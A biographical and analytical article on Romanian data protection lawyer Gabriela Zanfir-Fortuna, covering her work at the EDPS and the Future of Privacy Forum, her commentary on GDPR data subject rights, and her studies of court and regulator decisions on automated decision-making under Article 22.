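# Gabriela Zanfir-Fortuna: career and work in data protection law

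## Career and appointments, from Craiova to Brussels and Washington

Gabriela Zanfir-Fortuna is a Romanian lawyer who works on data protection law, which governs how organisations collect and use information about people. She is Vice President for Global Policy at the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a non-profit policy organisation headquartered in Washington, DC. From 2014 to 2016 she worked in Brussels for the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), while the EU was negotiating the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), now its main law on personal data.

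Lawyers consult her mainly as a commentator. She wrote the chapters on five GDPR articles for a commentary on the regulation that Oxford University Press published in 2020. She is also known for a study of automated decision-making, for which she, Katerina Demetzou and Sebastião Barros Vale received the Council of Europe's Stefano Rodotà Award in 2023. Much of her other writing explains new EU laws on data and AI, often to American readers whose companies are subject to them.

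Most of the public record of her career consists of biographies from FPF and from the hosts of events where she spoke. Their wording overlaps heavily, and she probably supplied much of it. The Federalist Society, an American association of conservative and libertarian lawyers that hosted her on a panel, notes beside her biography that speakers usually provide their own details. A podcast, a job advertisement and a staff list help establish some of the dates.

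### The law and the institutions

The GDPR is a regulation, so it applies directly in every EU member state without national laws to carry it out. The EU adopted it in 2016, and it replaced a 1995 directive in May 2018. It covers personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person, from a name to a phone's location history. An organisation needs a legal ground to use such data, such as consent or a contract with the person, and may not freely reuse it for an unrelated purpose. The law also applies to companies outside the EU that sell to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there.

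A data subject is the person the data are about. Data subjects can ask what an organisation holds on them, get a copy, have mistakes corrected, object to some uses and claim compensation for harm. Most of the matching duties fall on the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to use the data. A hospital that keeps patient records is a controller, and its patients are data subjects. A cloud company that only stores the records on the hospital's instructions is a processor and has narrower duties.

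Each member state has at least one data protection authority, an independent public body that enforces the law. It handles complaints, investigates controllers, and can fine them or order them to stop. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires this independent supervision. Until 2018 the national authorities met in the Article 29 Working Party, an advisory group named after an article of the 1995 directive. The European Data Protection Board then replaced it.

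The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), in Luxembourg, is the final authority on the meaning of EU law. National courts send it questions of interpretation, and its answers bind them. It can also strike down acts of the EU institutions and decide whether a draft international agreement is compatible with the EU treaties.

The EDPS oversees how the EU's own institutions use personal data and advises on new legislation. Its oversight falls under a separate law, whose present version has applied since December 2018 and follows the GDPR as closely as possible, according to a Court of Justice of the European Union factsheet on its data protection rulings. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, must consult the EDPS on proposals that affect the protection of personal data, but its advice is not binding. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *The EDPS as an advisor to EU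 institutions on policy and legislation* (2014) sets out how the office saw its advisory role. The policy paper dates from the June after Zanfir-Fortuna arrived.

### Craiova and Brussels

Zanfir-Fortuna took all her degrees at the University of Craiova, in south-western Romania. According to the Federalist Society, she received her law degree in 2009, a master's degree (LLM) in human rights in 2010 and a doctorate in law in 2013. Her thesis was on the rights of data subjects. In 2013 she also won the Junior Scholar Award at CPDP, a large annual data protection conference in Brussels, for a paper on the right to be forgotten.

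*FPF Welcomes New Fellows*, the Future of Privacy Forum's notice of her first appointment there, gives the most exact dates for her time at the EDPS: March 2014 to June 2016. She has said she spent "about two and a half years" there as a legal officer, but the dates make it nearer two and a quarter. She worked in the units for supervision and enforcement and for policy and consultation. According to the same notice, her subjects included international data transfers and the EU's large shared databases, in particular the Schengen Information System, through which police and border guards exchange alerts. She also represented the EDPS in subgroups of the Article 29 Working Party.

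The EDPS issues its opinions in the institution's name, so none of this shows that she wrote them. Her biographies describe a more modest role; the World Bank's speaker page, *Gabriela Zanfir-Fortuna*, for example, describes her as "part of the team" that advised on the GDPR and as a member of the litigation team. The institution's work in those years does show which arguments were being made around her.

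The GDPR came first. The Commission had proposed it in January 2012, and the European Parliament adopted its position on 12 March 2014, the month she started. In June 2015 Parliament, the Commission and the Council, where the national governments sit, began closed three-way talks on a final text. A month later the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) issued a second opinion on the proposal, *Europe's big opportunity* (2015). The opinion it had issued in March 2012, before she joined, remained valid. According to the European Parliament's *Personal data protection*, a summary in its legislative file, the second opinion addressed the institutions' rival positions and made specific recommendations to help them agree on time. They reached political agreement that December.

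In October 2015 the CJEU struck down the Commission decision behind Safe Harbour, a scheme that companies had used since 2000 to transfer personal data from the EU to the United States by certifying their own compliance. The Austrian campaigner Max Schrems had started the case. EU law lets personal data go to a foreign country without further conditions only if that country gives them an "adequate" level of protection, and the Court held that this means protection "essentially equivalent" to that in the EU. Much of the EDPS's work in her last nine months there involved applying that test.

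One subject was the Umbrella Agreement, a treaty between the EU and the US on data that police and prosecutors exchange. Negotiators had initialled the text in September 2015, a month before the ruling. The treaty adds safeguards to other agreements that authorise transfers, but does not authorise any itself. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) was worried that, once both sides had put the safeguards into their domestic law, the treaty would presume that transfers complied with EU transfer rules and needed no authority's approval. In its *Opinion 1/2016* of 12 February 2016, the EDPS supported having such a treaty but wanted an explanatory declaration to confirm that national authorities could still check whether a transfer was lawful. It called three other improvements essential: the safeguards should cover everyone and not only EU nationals, people should have an effective remedy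 in court, and the text should make clear that it did not authorise bulk transfers of sensitive data.

Some of her biographies say that she "advised" on the Umbrella Agreement, a text that the EDPS assessed but did not write. Giovanni Buttarelli, then the Supervisor, told a committee of the European Parliament that neither the EDPS nor the national authorities, which also assessed the text, had taken part in the earlier rounds of negotiations (Buttarelli, 2016, *EU-US "Umbrella Agreement"*). The EU and the US signed the treaty in June 2016, as she was leaving.

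The second transatlantic text was the Privacy Shield, the Commission's replacement for Safe Harbour. The Future of Privacy Forum lists her in the Article 29 Working Party drafting team that assessed it. The Working Party raised serious concerns. The European Data Protection Supervisor, a member of the Working Party, then published its own *Opinion on the EU-U.S. Privacy Shield draft adequacy decision* on 30 May 2016. It acknowledged that the draft improved on Safe Harbour but said that a decision the Court had already annulled was the wrong benchmark.

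Its objections fell into three groups. First, some EU principles were missing from the draft or vague, such as limits on how long a company may keep data and safeguards for automated processing. Second, American authorities could set the privacy principles aside for national security, law enforcement or any "public interest", and the EDPS wanted those purposes defined more precisely. Third, it doubted that complaining to an Ombudsperson was an adequate remedy for people who suspected surveillance, and it wanted the Ombudsperson to be independent of all other authorities, not only the intelligence agencies. In the EDPS's accompanying press release, *Privacy Shield* (2016), Buttarelli judged the draft "not robust enough to withstand future legal scrutiny before the Court". The Commission adopted the Privacy Shield in July 2016 after some changes. The CJEU struck it down four years later because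 US surveillance law did not limit access to what was strictly necessary and the Ombudsperson offered no adequate remedy, both weaknesses the EDPS had raised.

Her place on the litigation team is harder to fill in. The EDPS did appear before the CJEU while she worked there, for instance at a hearing on 5 April 2016 about a draft agreement to send Canada the data that airlines hold on their passengers. In its pleading notes the European Data Protection Supervisor (2016) described the draft as one piece of a patchwork of such deals, with others in force for the United States and Australia and one under negotiation with Mexico. The notes carry no name but the institution's, so they cannot settle whether she worked on the case. The Court later held that the EU could not conclude the agreement as drafted, because several provisions were incompatible with fundamental rights. Kuner (2017), in *Data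 Protection, Data Transfers, and International Agreements*, called that its most significant ruling on the international side of data protection since the Schrems case. (Christopher Kuner later co-edited the Oxford commentary to which she contributed.)

In March 2016 the European Data Protection Supervisor (2016) issued a more modest document that may better reflect her daily work, an overview of the previous year's European case law. Her two units had prepared it as an internal working paper. FPF lists "case-law overviews" among her tasks, though again no individual is credited for this one. Her best-known later studies use the same method of collecting decisions and sorting them by legal question.

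### Washington and the Future of Privacy Forum

She moved to the United States in 2016. In a spring 2019 interview with the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), *A Conversation with FPF's Gabriela Zanfir-Fortuna*, she recalled speaking at an event on EU law that FPF and the Goethe-Institut, the German cultural institute, held in Washington. She liked that FPF looked at the EU legal system as a whole, not only at a list of GDPR obligations. She had been at FPF for two and a half years by the time of the interview, which puts her start in about autumn 2016.

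Her first position was a non-resident fellowship. She tracked privacy research from around the world for a network of academics and companies, gave advice on EU privacy law and helped with blog posts. She also worked independently in these early years. *Gabriela Zanfir Fortuna*, a page from the Brussels research group LSTS, mentions independent advice on GDPR compliance to "different types of organizations" alongside her FPF job, but does not name any. VoiceAmerica's *Gabriela Zanfir-Fortuna*, a radio guest page, adds that she contributed as an independent expert to the 2018 *Handbook on European data protection law*, which the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency, the Council of Europe and the EDPS issued together. She also ran a personal blog, pdpEcho, where she wrote for herself rather than for FPF.

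By 2018 she was FPF's EU Policy Counsel, though her title is just "policy counsel" in the author note to *Privacy, Europe's Newest Luxury Export*, her *Scientific American* article with Barrett. She was Senior Counsel by spring 2019. Her title later included "Global Privacy", as her role widened from Europe to the rest of the world.

The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF)'s announcement that it had made her Vice President for Global Privacy is undated, but other records narrow down the date. On 28 April 2021, the podcast PrivacyCloud (2021) still introduced her as Senior Counsel. The announcement also covered the promotions of her colleagues John Verdi and Amelia Vance, and in it FPF's chief executive praised Verdi for "more than five years" of work. Verdi had started on 23 May 2016, according to FPF's *FPF Hires Vice President of Policy*, so the announcement came after late May 2021. On 19 July,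 FPF advertised for someone to direct its work on youth and education (*Director of Youth & Education Privacy*, 2021). If that was the post Vance had just left, the promotions date from June or July 2021.

The Future of Privacy Forum's (FPF) *Staff* page still listed her as Vice President for Global Privacy in December 2025, but by August 2026 FPF was calling her Vice President for Global Policy. Her current FPF biography, *Gabriela Zanfir-Fortuna*, gives no reason for the change. A plausible reason is that FPF appointed Matthew Reisman Vice President for U.S. Policy on 9 December 2025 (Future of Privacy Forum, 2025), and the two titles now match. The change probably does not mark a new interest in AI, because CPDP's speaker page, *Gabriela Zanfir-Fortuna*, uses her old title and already describes her as leading work on new technologies "including AI". She coordinates FPF's offices and partners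 in Brussels, Singapore, Nairobi and New Delhi.

In the 2019 interview she described her job as translation. The EU recognises two fundamental rights, one to private life and one to the protection of personal data, while Americans call both privacy and have more limited constitutional protection. She wrote reports and ran workshops to help each side understand the other. One workshop, in November 2017, brought engineers together with lawyers and officials, and she came away thinking privacy engineering could serve as a common language because engineers deal with concrete problems. Another project, with the publisher DataGuidance, compared the GDPR line by line with California's consumer privacy act. The two laws differ in scope, limits on data collection and accountability requirements, but both give people access to their data and extra protection to those under 16. According to the Sedona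 Conference's speaker page, *Gabriela Zanfir-Fortuna*, she has also testified to the US Federal Trade Commission on data portability (the right to take one's data from one service to another) and to a committee of the European Parliament on the proposed Data Governance Act.

FPF produces policy analysis, holds conferences and trains people, and companies fund a good part of this work. California Policy Lab's *Jules Polonetsky*, a biography of FPF's chief executive, describes FPF as supported by the chief privacy officers of more than 185 companies and by several foundations. MediaPost's *Ex-Commerce Department Official Joins Future Of Privacy Forum*, a trade press report from 2016, called it an "industry-funded think tank". FPF also runs a year-long course for officials on technologies such as machine learning and biometrics, so an organisation partly funded by companies helps to teach the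 people who regulate companies. Academics and advocates sit on its advisory board, according to the California Policy Lab biography. When FPF announced four new members of its board of directors, it stressed their experience in technology, law, business and public policy.

How much the company funding matters depends on the piece of work. The sharpest published criticism concerns a project outside Zanfir-Fortuna's area, the Student Privacy Pledge, a set of voluntary promises that FPF launched in 2014 for companies selling technology to schools. Ferrari, Cope and colleagues, writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that the 2020 version defined key terms badly and that many of its commitments no longer applied once a school or parent consented. Vance, who led FPF's work on students, replied for the organisation. The dispute was about the pledge's wording,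 not FPF's funding. Zanfir-Fortuna's own writing is easier to check because most of it discusses statutes and decisions that anyone can look up. Funding could still influence which questions FPF studies, and checking the citations would not reveal that.

### Academic affiliations and policy roles

She has worked with universities throughout her career. Her longest affiliation is as a researcher with LSTS, the Law, Science, Technology and Society research group at Vrije Universiteit Brussel. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Gabriela Zanfir-Fortuna*, a page for the office's twentieth-anniversary summit, also lists her as a guest lecturer at Maastricht University's European Centre on Privacy and Cybersecurity. Around 2020 she was a project scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, working on privacy in internet-connected devices.

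Computer scientists know her from FAccT, the Association for Computing Machinery's conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, which brings together technical researchers, lawyers and social scientists to study how automated systems affect people. As programme chair for law in 2020, she was responsible for the conference's legal papers. She was then elected to its executive committee for 2021–2022. In the same period she sat on the programme committees of several privacy conferences, including one run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

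Her link with the Global Privacy Assembly, the worldwide association of data protection authorities, also began with conference work. She helped to advise on the programme of its 2019 meeting in Tirana and now belongs to its Reference Panel, a group of outside experts the authorities can consult. In 2024, when Brazil held the G20 presidency, she was a member of the T20, which gathers think tanks to send economic policy proposals to the G20 group of large economies. She is also a founding member of the advisory board of Women in AI Governance, a professional network. The biographies record her membership of these three bodies but not what she did in them. Her speaking is better documented. IAPP's *Gabriela Zanfir-Fortuna*, from the main professional association for privacy officers, lists eleven contributions between 2021 and 2025, on subjects from the legal grounds for using data to the regulation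 of chatbots.

The European work she oversees at FPF includes the Brussels Privacy Symposium, an annual event for academics, officials, companies and campaigners. FPF organises it with the Brussels Privacy Hub, another centre at Vrije Universiteit Brussel. On its *Brussels Privacy Symposium 2026* page, FPF announced the tenth edition, "The Next Decade of Data Protection: Retreat or Reinvention?", to be held on 13 October 2026.

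## Commentary on the rights of data subjects

Zanfir-Fortuna's early publications and her chapters in the Oxford commentary are doctrinal writing, the traditional kind of legal scholarship, in which the author works out what a rule means from its wording, its place in the statute, its history and the cases that have applied it. Judges work in much the same way. In *RW v Österreichische Post AG*, Advocate General Giovanni Pitruzzella (2022) summarised the CJEU's settled case law, under which interpretation must consider a provision's wording, its context and the aims of the law it belongs to. If several readings remain open, the Court prefers the one that keeps the provision effective. Advocates General advise the Court by proposing an answer to a case before the judges decide it.

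A good commentator can show that a reading contradicts another article, or that a supposedly new rule is decades old. Where the text allows two readings, she can only argue for one of them until the Court of Justice of the European Union settles the question. Even the Court's own advisers can get such questions wrong. In 2023 one of them advised on the case of a German patient who wanted a copy of their dental records. The GDPR makes a first copy free, but German law let dentists charge for it. The GDPR also allows member states to restrict people's rights to protect public health or the rights of others, and the adviser concluded after a long analysis that Germany could keep the charge if it covered only actual costs. The judges disagreed. According to the Court's press release, national law cannot make patients pay for a first copy, even to protect dentists' economic interests, and patients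 need not give reasons for asking.

### The thesis and the 2014 book

The US Federal Trade Commission's *Data Portability Workshop Bios* says her doctorate was in civil law, which deals with disputes between private parties. The Sedona Conference's biography, which lists her as a Future of Privacy Forum vice president, describes the thesis as a study of data subjects' rights "from the perspective of their adjudication in civil law". This suggests that she examined what people can get from a court when a company ignores their rights. The thesis also covered the right to data portability, which in 2013 existed only in the European Commission's proposal for the GDPR.

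In 2014 the legal publisher C.H. Beck released her book *Protecția datelor personale. Drepturile persoanei vizate* ("Personal data protection. The rights of the data subject") in Bucharest. It covers the same subject as her thesis, so it probably grew out of that work. Her biographies do not summarise the conclusions of either.

*Operatorul de date cu caracter personal* (Zanfir, 2015), a short article from the following year, shows her approach more clearly. It describes the controller as the holder of the obligations that correspond to the right to data protection. The idea comes from private law, where one person's right to payment is another person's debt. Identifying the controller matters because people cannot enforce a right without knowing whom to sue. Zanfir drew up a simple grid of criteria for doing so, discussed joint controllers and processors under the draft GDPR, and examined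 how a Romanian court had applied the existing rules.

### The right to be forgotten

The Commission's 2012 proposal for the GDPR included a "right to be forgotten". Critics thought it would harm free speech and the internet economy, or that it could not work because copies spread beyond anyone's control. In her prize-winning paper, "Tracing the Right to Be Forgotten in the Short History of Data Protection Law ...", Zanfir-Fortuna disputed the assumption that the right was new.

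She first separated the right into its component powers. Under the draft, people could demand erasure if a controller no longer needed the data for their original purpose, if they withdrew the consent it relied on, if they objected to the use, or if the use broke the regulation in some other way. She then found most of these powers in older laws. Germany's 1977 act let people have data erased or "blocked", meaning the organisation kept them but could no longer freely use them. France's 1978 act required an organisation that had passed data on to tell the recipient about a correction or deletion. The 1995 directive gave people a right to erasure or blocking whenever the use of their data did not comply with it, "in particular" when the data were incomplete or inaccurate.

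The most disputed part of the draft would have required a controller that had made personal data public to tell third parties that the person wanted links and copies erased. Nobody could comply if that meant reaching every copy. Zanfir-Fortuna answered with a distinction from contract law between duties to achieve a result and duties of best efforts. A haulier must deliver the goods, while a doctor must treat the patient competently but does not promise a cure. She classed the duty to inform third parties as one of best efforts, so a controller would breach it by not trying properly, and not simply because a copy survived. According to a commentary on model rules for international contracts, which her paper also cites, more effort is expected from a highly specialised firm than from a less sophisticated one. By that logic, a large platform would have to do more than an amateur blogger.

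In *The EU Proposal for a General Data Protection Regulation*, Mantelero (2013) also looked for the right's origins in older law, tracing the idea to existing European and American legal frameworks.

The CJEU soon had to consider whether the directive gave people a right to be forgotten. In 1998 the newspaper *La Vanguardia* had printed a notice about the debts of a Spaniard, Mario Costeja. Cunningham recounts in *Privacy Law That Does Not Protect Privacy* that the notice was only thirty-six words long, but Google searches for Costeja's name still returned it some fifteen years later. The case was still pending when Zanfir-Fortuna submitted the published version of her paper, before she joined the EDPS. An Advocate General had already advised the Court that the directive gave Costeja no right to be forgotten.

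The Court ruled for Costeja in May 2014, in the judgment known as *Google Spain*, relying on the directive's existing rights to erasure and objection. It held that information that was lawful and accurate when published could become irrelevant or excessive over time, and that Google then had to remove the link from searches for the person's name unless the public had a stronger interest in finding it. The notice could stay on the newspaper's website.

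This strongly supports her main claim, since the Court needed no new statute. But the Advocate General had found no such right in the same provisions, so the result was hardly obvious from the old law. The Court also applied the right to a search engine that linked to someone else's lawful publication, which is very different from a German office deleting its own files in 1977.

The final GDPR largely bears out her argument about best efforts, which *Google Spain* did not test. Article 17(2) requires a controller that has made data public to take "reasonable steps" to inform others, taking account of the available technology and the cost.

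### The Oxford commentary

*The General Data Protection Regulation: A Commentary*, which Kuner edited with Christopher Docksey and Lee Bygrave, explains the GDPR article by article, covering the reasons for each rule, its legal background and its terms. Zanfir-Fortuna's chapters on Articles 13 and 14 cover what controllers must tell people when they collect data from them directly or obtain it elsewhere. Her other three chapters cover the right of access (Article 15), the right to object (Article 21) and compensation (Article 82).

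When the commentary came out in 2020, the GDPR had applied for less than two years and the CJEU had said little about these articles, so commentators had to work mainly from the text, the drafting history and rulings on the old directive. Most of the important judgments date from 2023 onwards, and readers now need to check the chapters against them. Her Future of Privacy Forum biography lists no later edition.

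She gave a shorter account of these rights in autumn 2020, on a podcast of the Federalist Society's Regulatory Transparency Project. In the transcript, *Implications of Data Portability*, she described their "ultimate goal" as giving people control over their personal data. She also pointed out that they apply to public bodies as well as companies, and protect employees and taxpayers as well as consumers.

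### From access to damages

A hypothetical case shows how the articles fit together. Ana buys a lamp from an online shop, which builds a profile of her and gives it to other companies. She then starts getting letters from a lender she has never heard of. Under Article 13, the shop should have told her about the profiling and sharing when it took her order. Under Article 14, the lender owed her its own notice within a month at the latest, because it got her data from the shop.

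Ana asks a shop for her data under Article 15. The shop sends a printout and says it shared her data with "marketing partners". It thinks this is enough because Article 15 refers to "recipients or categories of recipient". Two Austrian courts had accepted a similar answer from Österreichische Post, the country's main postal company, before the Austrian Supreme Court referred the question to the CJEU.

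Pitruzzella found the wording inconclusive and looked at the structure of the law. Articles 13 and 14 place a duty on the controller, but Article 15 gives a right to the individual, so the individual should choose between names and categories. Someone who knows only the categories cannot check whether the data went to authorised recipients, or exercise any rights against them. The Court reached the same result in January 2023, so the shop must name the companies unless it cannot identify them or can show that Ana's request is manifestly unfounded or excessive. The reasoning depends on the contrast with Articles 13 and 14, so it does not imply that every general privacy notice must name every recipient.

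In May 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a "copy" of a person's data must be a faithful and intelligible reproduction of all of it, and that the controller must supply extracts or whole documents where the data would not make sense without them. An Advocate General at the Court later said, in a case about credit scoring, that trade secrets and other people's rights can restrict what the controller hands over but should not lead it to refuse all information.

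Ana finds that the shop has marked her as "probably in debt", and she objects under Article 21. Her right to stop direct marketing is absolute. If the shop also uses the profile for another purpose, such as detecting fraud, on the basis of its legitimate interests, she has to give reasons connected with her situation. The shop must then stop unless it demonstrates compelling grounds that override her interests. Under the 1995 directive, the individual needed compelling grounds, so the GDPR made objecting considerably easier. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the CJEU held that when someone objects, a controller without overriding grounds must also erase the data without undue delay.

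Finally, Ana claims 1,000 euros under Article 82 because the label humiliated her. This claim is the part of the case closest to Zanfir-Fortuna's thesis. The main ruling, from May 2023, again involved Österreichische Post, which had used an algorithm to estimate Austrians' political leanings and had upset a man by linking him to a party. Matheson's *AG Considers Right to Compensation Under GDPR for Stolen Data*, a law firm's briefing, lists the conditions the Court set. Ana must show a breach of the GDPR and material or non-material damage resulting from it, but national courts cannot require the damage to reach a minimum degree of seriousness. She can therefore win on humiliation alone if she proves that the shop's breach caused it. National rules determine the amount, which may be small.

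The shop might reply that she asked for her data only to set up a claim. Advocate General Szpunar considered that defence in September 2025, in a case involving the German optician Brillen Rottler. According to Matheson's *AG clarifies when a DSAR constitutes an abuse of GDPR rights*, Szpunar advised that a history of similar claims does not prove abuse by itself and that the purpose behind the request is decisive. The Court has since given its judgment, on 19 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Advocate General Szpunar delivered opinion in Case C-526/24*.

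### The Court's reference to her work

According to her Future of Privacy Forum biography, the CJEU references her scholarship on the GDPR, but the biography does not name the case. Advocates General often cite academic writing and the Court's judgments very rarely do, so the reference is more likely to be in an opinion. It is not in the opinions on Österreichische Post's recipients, the dental records or credit scoring, although the credit scoring opinion lists nine academic works on a single phrase in Article 15. For now, the biography is the only support for the claim. A citation in an opinion would show that an Advocate General found her work useful, but not that the judges adopted her reading.

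### Data portability at the Federal Trade Commission

On 22 September 2020 Zanfir-Fortuna discussed data portability at a public FTC workshop. FPF calls her contribution testimony, while the FTC listed her as a panellist, alongside officials from the European Commission and California and two other lawyers.

Zanfir-Fortuna told the FTC that data portability serves both to give individuals control and to help companies compete, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *FPF Testifies at FTC Data Portability Workshop* (2020). She also raised practical problems: companies have to verify the requester's identity, photographs and conversations contain other people's data, and the new service may have weaker security than the old one. She and Karolina Mojzesowicz, a European Commission official, both stressed that organisations had received very few portability requests in the GDPR's first two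 years.

On the podcast a few weeks later, she explained that people must get the data in a machine-readable format, but that the right is narrow. It covers data that people provide, such as uploaded photos, and regulators have extended this to data a service observes, such as an activity log, but it excludes what a company infers. It applies only if the company relies on consent or a contract to use the data. Ana could take her order history to another shop, but not the label "probably in debt", even though she can see the label under Article 15 and object to it under Article 21.

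Zanfir-Fortuna mentioned an early form of portability, the EU's 2002 rule that let people keep their phone number when they changed provider. Peter Swire, a law professor on the same panel and a senior fellow at FPF, thought phone numbers were a misleading precedent. He argued that most people want others to know their number, so moving it raises few of the privacy and security risks of moving a whole account. Zanfir-Fortuna had raised similar risks at the FTC workshop.

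## Studies of court and regulator decisions on automated systems

Zanfir-Fortuna's best-known studies examine how courts and data protection authorities have applied Article 22 and the rest of the GDPR to automated systems. Article 22 restricts automated decisions, such as when a lender's software turns down an online loan application within seconds.

### What Article 22 requires

The rule derives from a French law of the late 1970s. The 1995 directive contained a version of it, but authorities hardly enforced it before 2018.

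In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case, the CJEU held that Article 22 of the GDPR applies only when three conditions are met. First, there must be a decision, a term the GDPR does not define and the Court reads broadly. Second, the decision must be "based solely on automated processing". This includes profiling, which is the use of personal data to evaluate or predict things such as someone's health, finances or reliability. Third, the decision must have legal effects for the person or affect them in a similarly significant way. The GDPR's preamble gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention.

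A controller may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Ana's lender would probably rely on the contract exception. According to the conference slides *AI Act and GDPR Interplay*, the proposed Digital Omnibus would extend this exception to decisions that a human could also have made. The lender would have to let Ana ask for a human to intervene, give her side and contest the refusal. A law that authorises automated decisions must include its own safeguards, and stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin.

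### The 2022 case-law study

In May 2022 FPF published *Automated Decision-Making Under the GDPR*, by Zanfir-Fortuna and her colleague Sebastião Barros Vale, then FPF's EU policy counsel. They gathered publicly available rulings, regulators' decisions and guidance, and added facts from press releases, annual reports and news stories. The cut-off was April 2022, according to the introduction reprinted in ComplexDiscovery's *Serving Mankind?* (2022).

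The *FPF Report*, the Future of Privacy Forum's summary of the study, covers "more than 70 cases" from 18 countries in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), the UK and the European Data Protection Supervisor. Nineteen were court rulings. The other fifty or so came from regulators and included general guidance, so not every case was a dispute. Many concerned schools and universities, gig workers, credit scores or welfare benefits, and others dealt with gun licences and tax fraud.

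Much of the study is about the word "solely". A company cannot escape Article 22 by having an employee click "confirm" on whatever the software recommends. *ADM Case Law under the GDPR*, Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna's (2022) slides on the study, lists what authorities look for: whether the employee has the power and competence to change the outcome, what the internal procedures require, and whether staff have had proper training. A Portuguese university, for example, used software to watch students for signs of cheating during exams. Professors decided whether to investigate a student or invalidate an exam, but the Portuguese authority still applied Article 22. The Future of Privacy Forum concludes from this, in *GDPR and the AI Act interplay*, that people with the final say also need clear instructions on when to follow the software and when not to.

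Courts found it harder to say which effects are significant. At a 2021 Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) panel that Zanfir-Fortuna moderated, Uber's data protection officer, Simon Hania, discussed three rulings by the Amsterdam District Court. According to FPF's *At the intersection of AI and Data Protection law* (2021), the court held that Uber's software matched drivers with passengers without human involvement, but that this did not affect drivers significantly. It also held that Article 22 did not cover Uber's deactivation of drivers' accounts, because a human made the final decision. The court did apply the article to Ola, another ride-hailing company, which automatically docked drivers' pay for misconduct. According to Michelakaki's *FPF at IAPP's Europe Data Protection Congress 2022* (2022), Hania later pointed out that matching also affects drivers' earnings. In April 2023 the Amsterdam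 Court of Appeal largely reversed the two Uber rulings, so this part of the study is out of date.

The study's main finding is that people often win cases about automated systems without relying on Article 22 of the GDPR. French and Swedish authorities stopped schools from using facial recognition to control entry or take attendance, because the schools had no valid legal ground and the technology was not necessary or proportionate. Neither authority considered whether Article 22 applied. The Dutch authority found that a system for detecting benefit fraud breached the GDPR's fairness principle because the system took account of whether parents claiming childcare benefits had dual nationality.

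The authors also found that when regulators held an automated process unlawful, they almost always ordered the controller to correct it, for example by deleting the data or stopping the practice, instead of only imposing a fine. The study includes only cases that an authority or court took up and made public, so this finding does not show that unlawful systems are usually stopped. A rejected job applicant, for example, may never learn that software made the decision. Collecting decisions is a good way to learn how authorities apply the law and where they disagree, and Gintare Pazereckaite, a legal officer at the European Data Protection Board, praised the study for exposing their inconsistencies. Researchers would need a sample of the systems in use to estimate how often automated decisions harm people or how many breaches go unpunished.

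### "The Thin Red Line"

In the second study, *The thin red line*, published in *Computer Law & Security Review*, Demetzou, Zanfir-Fortuna and Barros Vale (2023) used the main finding to make an argument about data protection law worldwide. They examined how far this law protects people from automated decisions based on their data, first analysing enforcement by European authorities and then comparing the laws of Brazil, Mexico, Argentina, Colombia, China and South Africa.

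Of the six countries, only Colombia lacks a specific rule on automated decisions. The authors argue that people are protected even where such a rule is missing or does not apply, because general data protection laws cover any automated use of personal data and set strong transparency and fairness requirements. The Council of Europe, the human rights organisation behind the first binding data protection treaty, gave the article its 2023 Stefano Rodotà Award for best academic article. In the Future of Privacy Forum's announcement, *FPF Paper, "The Thin Red Line …"* (2023), Zanfir-Fortuna said that existing obligations are "more pressing than possible future AI legislation" because they already apply.

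The preliminary results that FPF presented at the 2021 panel covered Japan, South Korea and India, but the finished article covered Mexico, Argentina and Colombia instead. Similarities between the laws are to be expected at least in Brazil's case, because its law borrowed heavily from the GDPR. However, Brazil's rule covers automated decisions that affect a person's "interests", which seems broader than Article 22, and lets people request a review. The Brazilian law professor Laura Schertel Mendes said at the panel that it was unclear whether a human had to carry out that review.

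A Hungarian case at the end of the 2022 study illustrates the argument. A bank ran recordings of customer calls through an AI system that was supposed to detect emotions, so that staff could call the most upset customers back first. In February 2022 the Hungarian authority decided that Article 22 was not at issue, because the system only ranked customers and left any further action to the bank. It still fined the bank more than 650,000 euros for breaching duties that apply whether or not a computer makes the final decision. The voice recordings were personal data, and the bank had no valid legal ground to analyse them, did not tell customers what it was doing and did not respect their right to object. It had also reused the data for an unrelated purpose and had not built data protection into the system's design.

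### SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet Austria

The CJEU first interpreted Article 22 in December 2023, after both studies came out (Verfassungsblog, *To Score Is to Decide*, 2023). The case involved a German woman who could not get a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave the lender a negative assessment of her. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the details secret. It said it made no decisions itself, since its customers chose whether to lend.

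The CJEU held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. The judges also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's action counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

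The ruling supports the two studies on two points. The Court held that Article 22 is a prohibition and not merely a right that people have to invoke, which is how authorities had treated it according to the 2022 study. It also held that a national law allowing automated decisions must comply with the GDPR's general principles and its list of legal grounds as well as with Article 22, which is close to the central argument of "The Thin Red Line".

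But the ruling also makes that argument less necessary. The authors had stressed that Article 22 had a high threshold, so people often had to rely on other rules. In 2022, FPF could still write that courts and authorities had generally not treated a prediction or recommendation as a fully automated decision. Since SCHUFA, a score can count as one even if someone at another company makes the final decision. It is still unclear how heavily that company must rely on the score, because SCHUFA was an easy case in which refusals were nearly automatic. The Hungarian bank's ranking would probably still fall outside Article 22, since waiting longer for a call back is much less serious than being refused a loan.

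The second ruling, from February 2025, was about explanations. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The information she later received suggested that her credit was very good. According to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company that ran the check must describe the procedure it actually applied, so that she can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough. Explaining how different data would have changed the result may help. Ana's lender, for example, could tell her that it would have approved the loan without the label. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

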